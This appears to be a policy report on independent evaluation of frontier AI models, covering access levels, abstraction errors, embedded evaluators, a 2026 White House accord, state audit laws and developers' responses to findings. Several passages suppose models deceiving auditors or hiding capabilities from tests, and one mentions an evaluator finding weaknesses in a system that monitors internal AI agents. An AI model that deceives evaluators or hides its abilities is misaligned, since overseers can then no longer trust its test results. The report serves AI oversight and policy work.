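The example budget of $400,000 falls within the AAL-1 range. Brundage and colleagues don't expect auditors at that level to find capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation. Even if the auditors rule out deception by the company, the model could still be deceiving them.

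### Levels of access

The assurance an evaluator can give depends partly on access to the model. In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues defined three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities. At AL1, or "black-box" access, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, but they get little other information. At AL2, or "grey-box" access, they can also see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. At AL3, or "white-box" access, they can see all the internal activity and train the model further.

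Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for the largest advances or when a release depends on the results. They think the three levels match what the EU code calls "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define that term.

An evaluator with only AL1 access can't train the model to bring out hidden abilities, so they usually have to report that it may still be hiding some. But developers have reason to hesitate before giving deeper access, because word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

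### Testing the wrong thing

A conclusion can be right about the model the evaluator tested and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

- **Portfolio blindness:** the auditor examines the well-behaved flagship model, while a riskier internal model or custom version goes unexamined.
- **Configuration drift:** the developer adds a tool or loosens a filter after the test, so the result no longer describes the system people use.
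- **Unsafe combinations:** a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when a scaffold links many smaller steps.
- **Boundary mismatch:** the public product is secure, but thieves can steal the model's weights from poorly guarded training systems.

Each of these affects how the budget should be divided. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator has $100,000 for cyberattack tests and thinks there is a 20% chance that the public flagship model has the capability and a 60% chance that a newer internal model does. With the harm weight and test costs from the earlier example, spending everything on the flagship leaves an expected loss of 3.14, while spending about $77,000 on the internal model and $23,000 on the flagship reduces it to 1.27.

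Testing the stronger model first might work even better, because a weaker relative probably lacks any ability that the stronger one lacks. But the evaluator has to know that the internal model exists, so it should spend an early part of the budget listing the developer's models, their users and their tools. It can also reserve some money for a short retest after release to guard against drift. Tests of complete systems and of the security around the weights address the last two errors.

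### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access like that of the developer's own risk staff. This should make it easier to learn what there is to test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, though they had planned to spend two. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

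Both reviews were narrow and depended on the developer's consent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since promised ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk teams. METR relies mainly on donations, but a larger system of embedded evaluators would need other funding.

In September, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a developer's privileged staff, full control over what they write, and protection from retaliation. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, and their pay shouldn't depend on what they find. The signatories also want each developer to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

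Critics worry that embedded evaluators will come to identify with the company. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, describes auditors who go to staff drinks and end up criticising their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust Anthropic's right to redact reports, although Amodei says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

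But Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Evaluators who work in the building have more chances to talk to staff. METR described one weakness it found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems. Regulators in other industries accept the same trade-off. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and bank supervisors work permanently inside the largest banks.

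Charnock et al. favour continuous assessment by embedded evaluators, with colleagues who are not embedded reviewing the findings. They also recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, in which evaluators state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. These measures seem more useful than keeping evaluators out, because an outsider who never learns about a riskier internal model can't report on it, however independent they are.

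Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could reassure developers by letting them withdraw before the evaluator publishes. This would undermine the arrangement, because readers would then see mostly favourable reports and learn much less from a clean one.

### The accord and the new laws

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says companies should have four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry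 self-regulation, and Amodei called it only "a start".

The outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work, but in practice each company can decide which auditor to hire, what to pay and how much to show them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and still meet its commitment. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

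Three states have gone further, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, while AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

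Only the Illinois law requires an audit. The developer chooses and hires the auditor, but the law sets the scope, which is whether the developer met the law's requirements, including publishing and following a safety framework. The law also has rules on access and on publishing the results. A developer with vague thresholds could pass such an audit without anyone independently measuring what its models can do, so the audit complements capability evaluation but can't replace it.

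### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies responded to outside evaluations. It covered 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 concerned a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, that it linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

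Companies may have fixed more problems than this suggests, since a developer can change a model without crediting the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues note that government testers in the UK and US found problems that developers corrected before release. But without a public record, outsiders can't tell whether a developer fixed a problem.

Evaluators should also consider whether developers will act on findings when deciding how to spend their budgets, because the expected-loss calculation assumes that finding a capability prevents the harm. If a developer acts on only half the findings in some area, each dollar of testing there averts half as much harm as the calculation predicts. Before testing begins, an evaluator can ask the developer to state in writing what it will do if the model passes the threshold. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish a follow-up report stating which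 recommendations they will adopt. They also want serious unresolved problems to go to the board and, if necessary, to a government body.

### What accounting has that AI evaluation lacks

Financial auditors may disagree about an estimate, but they share settled rules on evidence, sampling and the wording of an opinion. AI evaluators have only the beginnings of such rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum terms for independence, access and transparency, and several evaluation groups have adopted it. But there is no agreed standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, or for how large a change in a model should cancel an earlier conclusion. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a more basic problem. Evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure.

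Auditors of US public companies also answer to the PCAOB, a board Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The board can inspect audits and punish firms for bad work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit body for AI. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. California's register is a small step in this direction.

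Accounting has standards and oversight, but auditors still have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. AI evaluators who depend on developers for contracts have the same problem. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, and they wanted progress on new payment models by the end of 2026.

Accountants also have a long record of their own mistakes. When a company finds a material error in accounts it has already published, it has to correct them, so researchers can count how often a clean audit opinion turned out to be wrong. Nobody keeps a comparable record for AI evaluations, so evaluators have little to check their estimates against.

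Evaluators could start to estimate how often clean results are wrong by retesting older models with newer scaffolds and larger token budgets. If 6 of 40 models that once passed a hacking test turned out to have had the ability all along, the error rate for those clean results would be about 15%. That figure would be too low if some models hid the ability both times, and it would describe older models better than new ones. But it would give evaluators a measured starting point for detection risk, which they now mostly have to guess.
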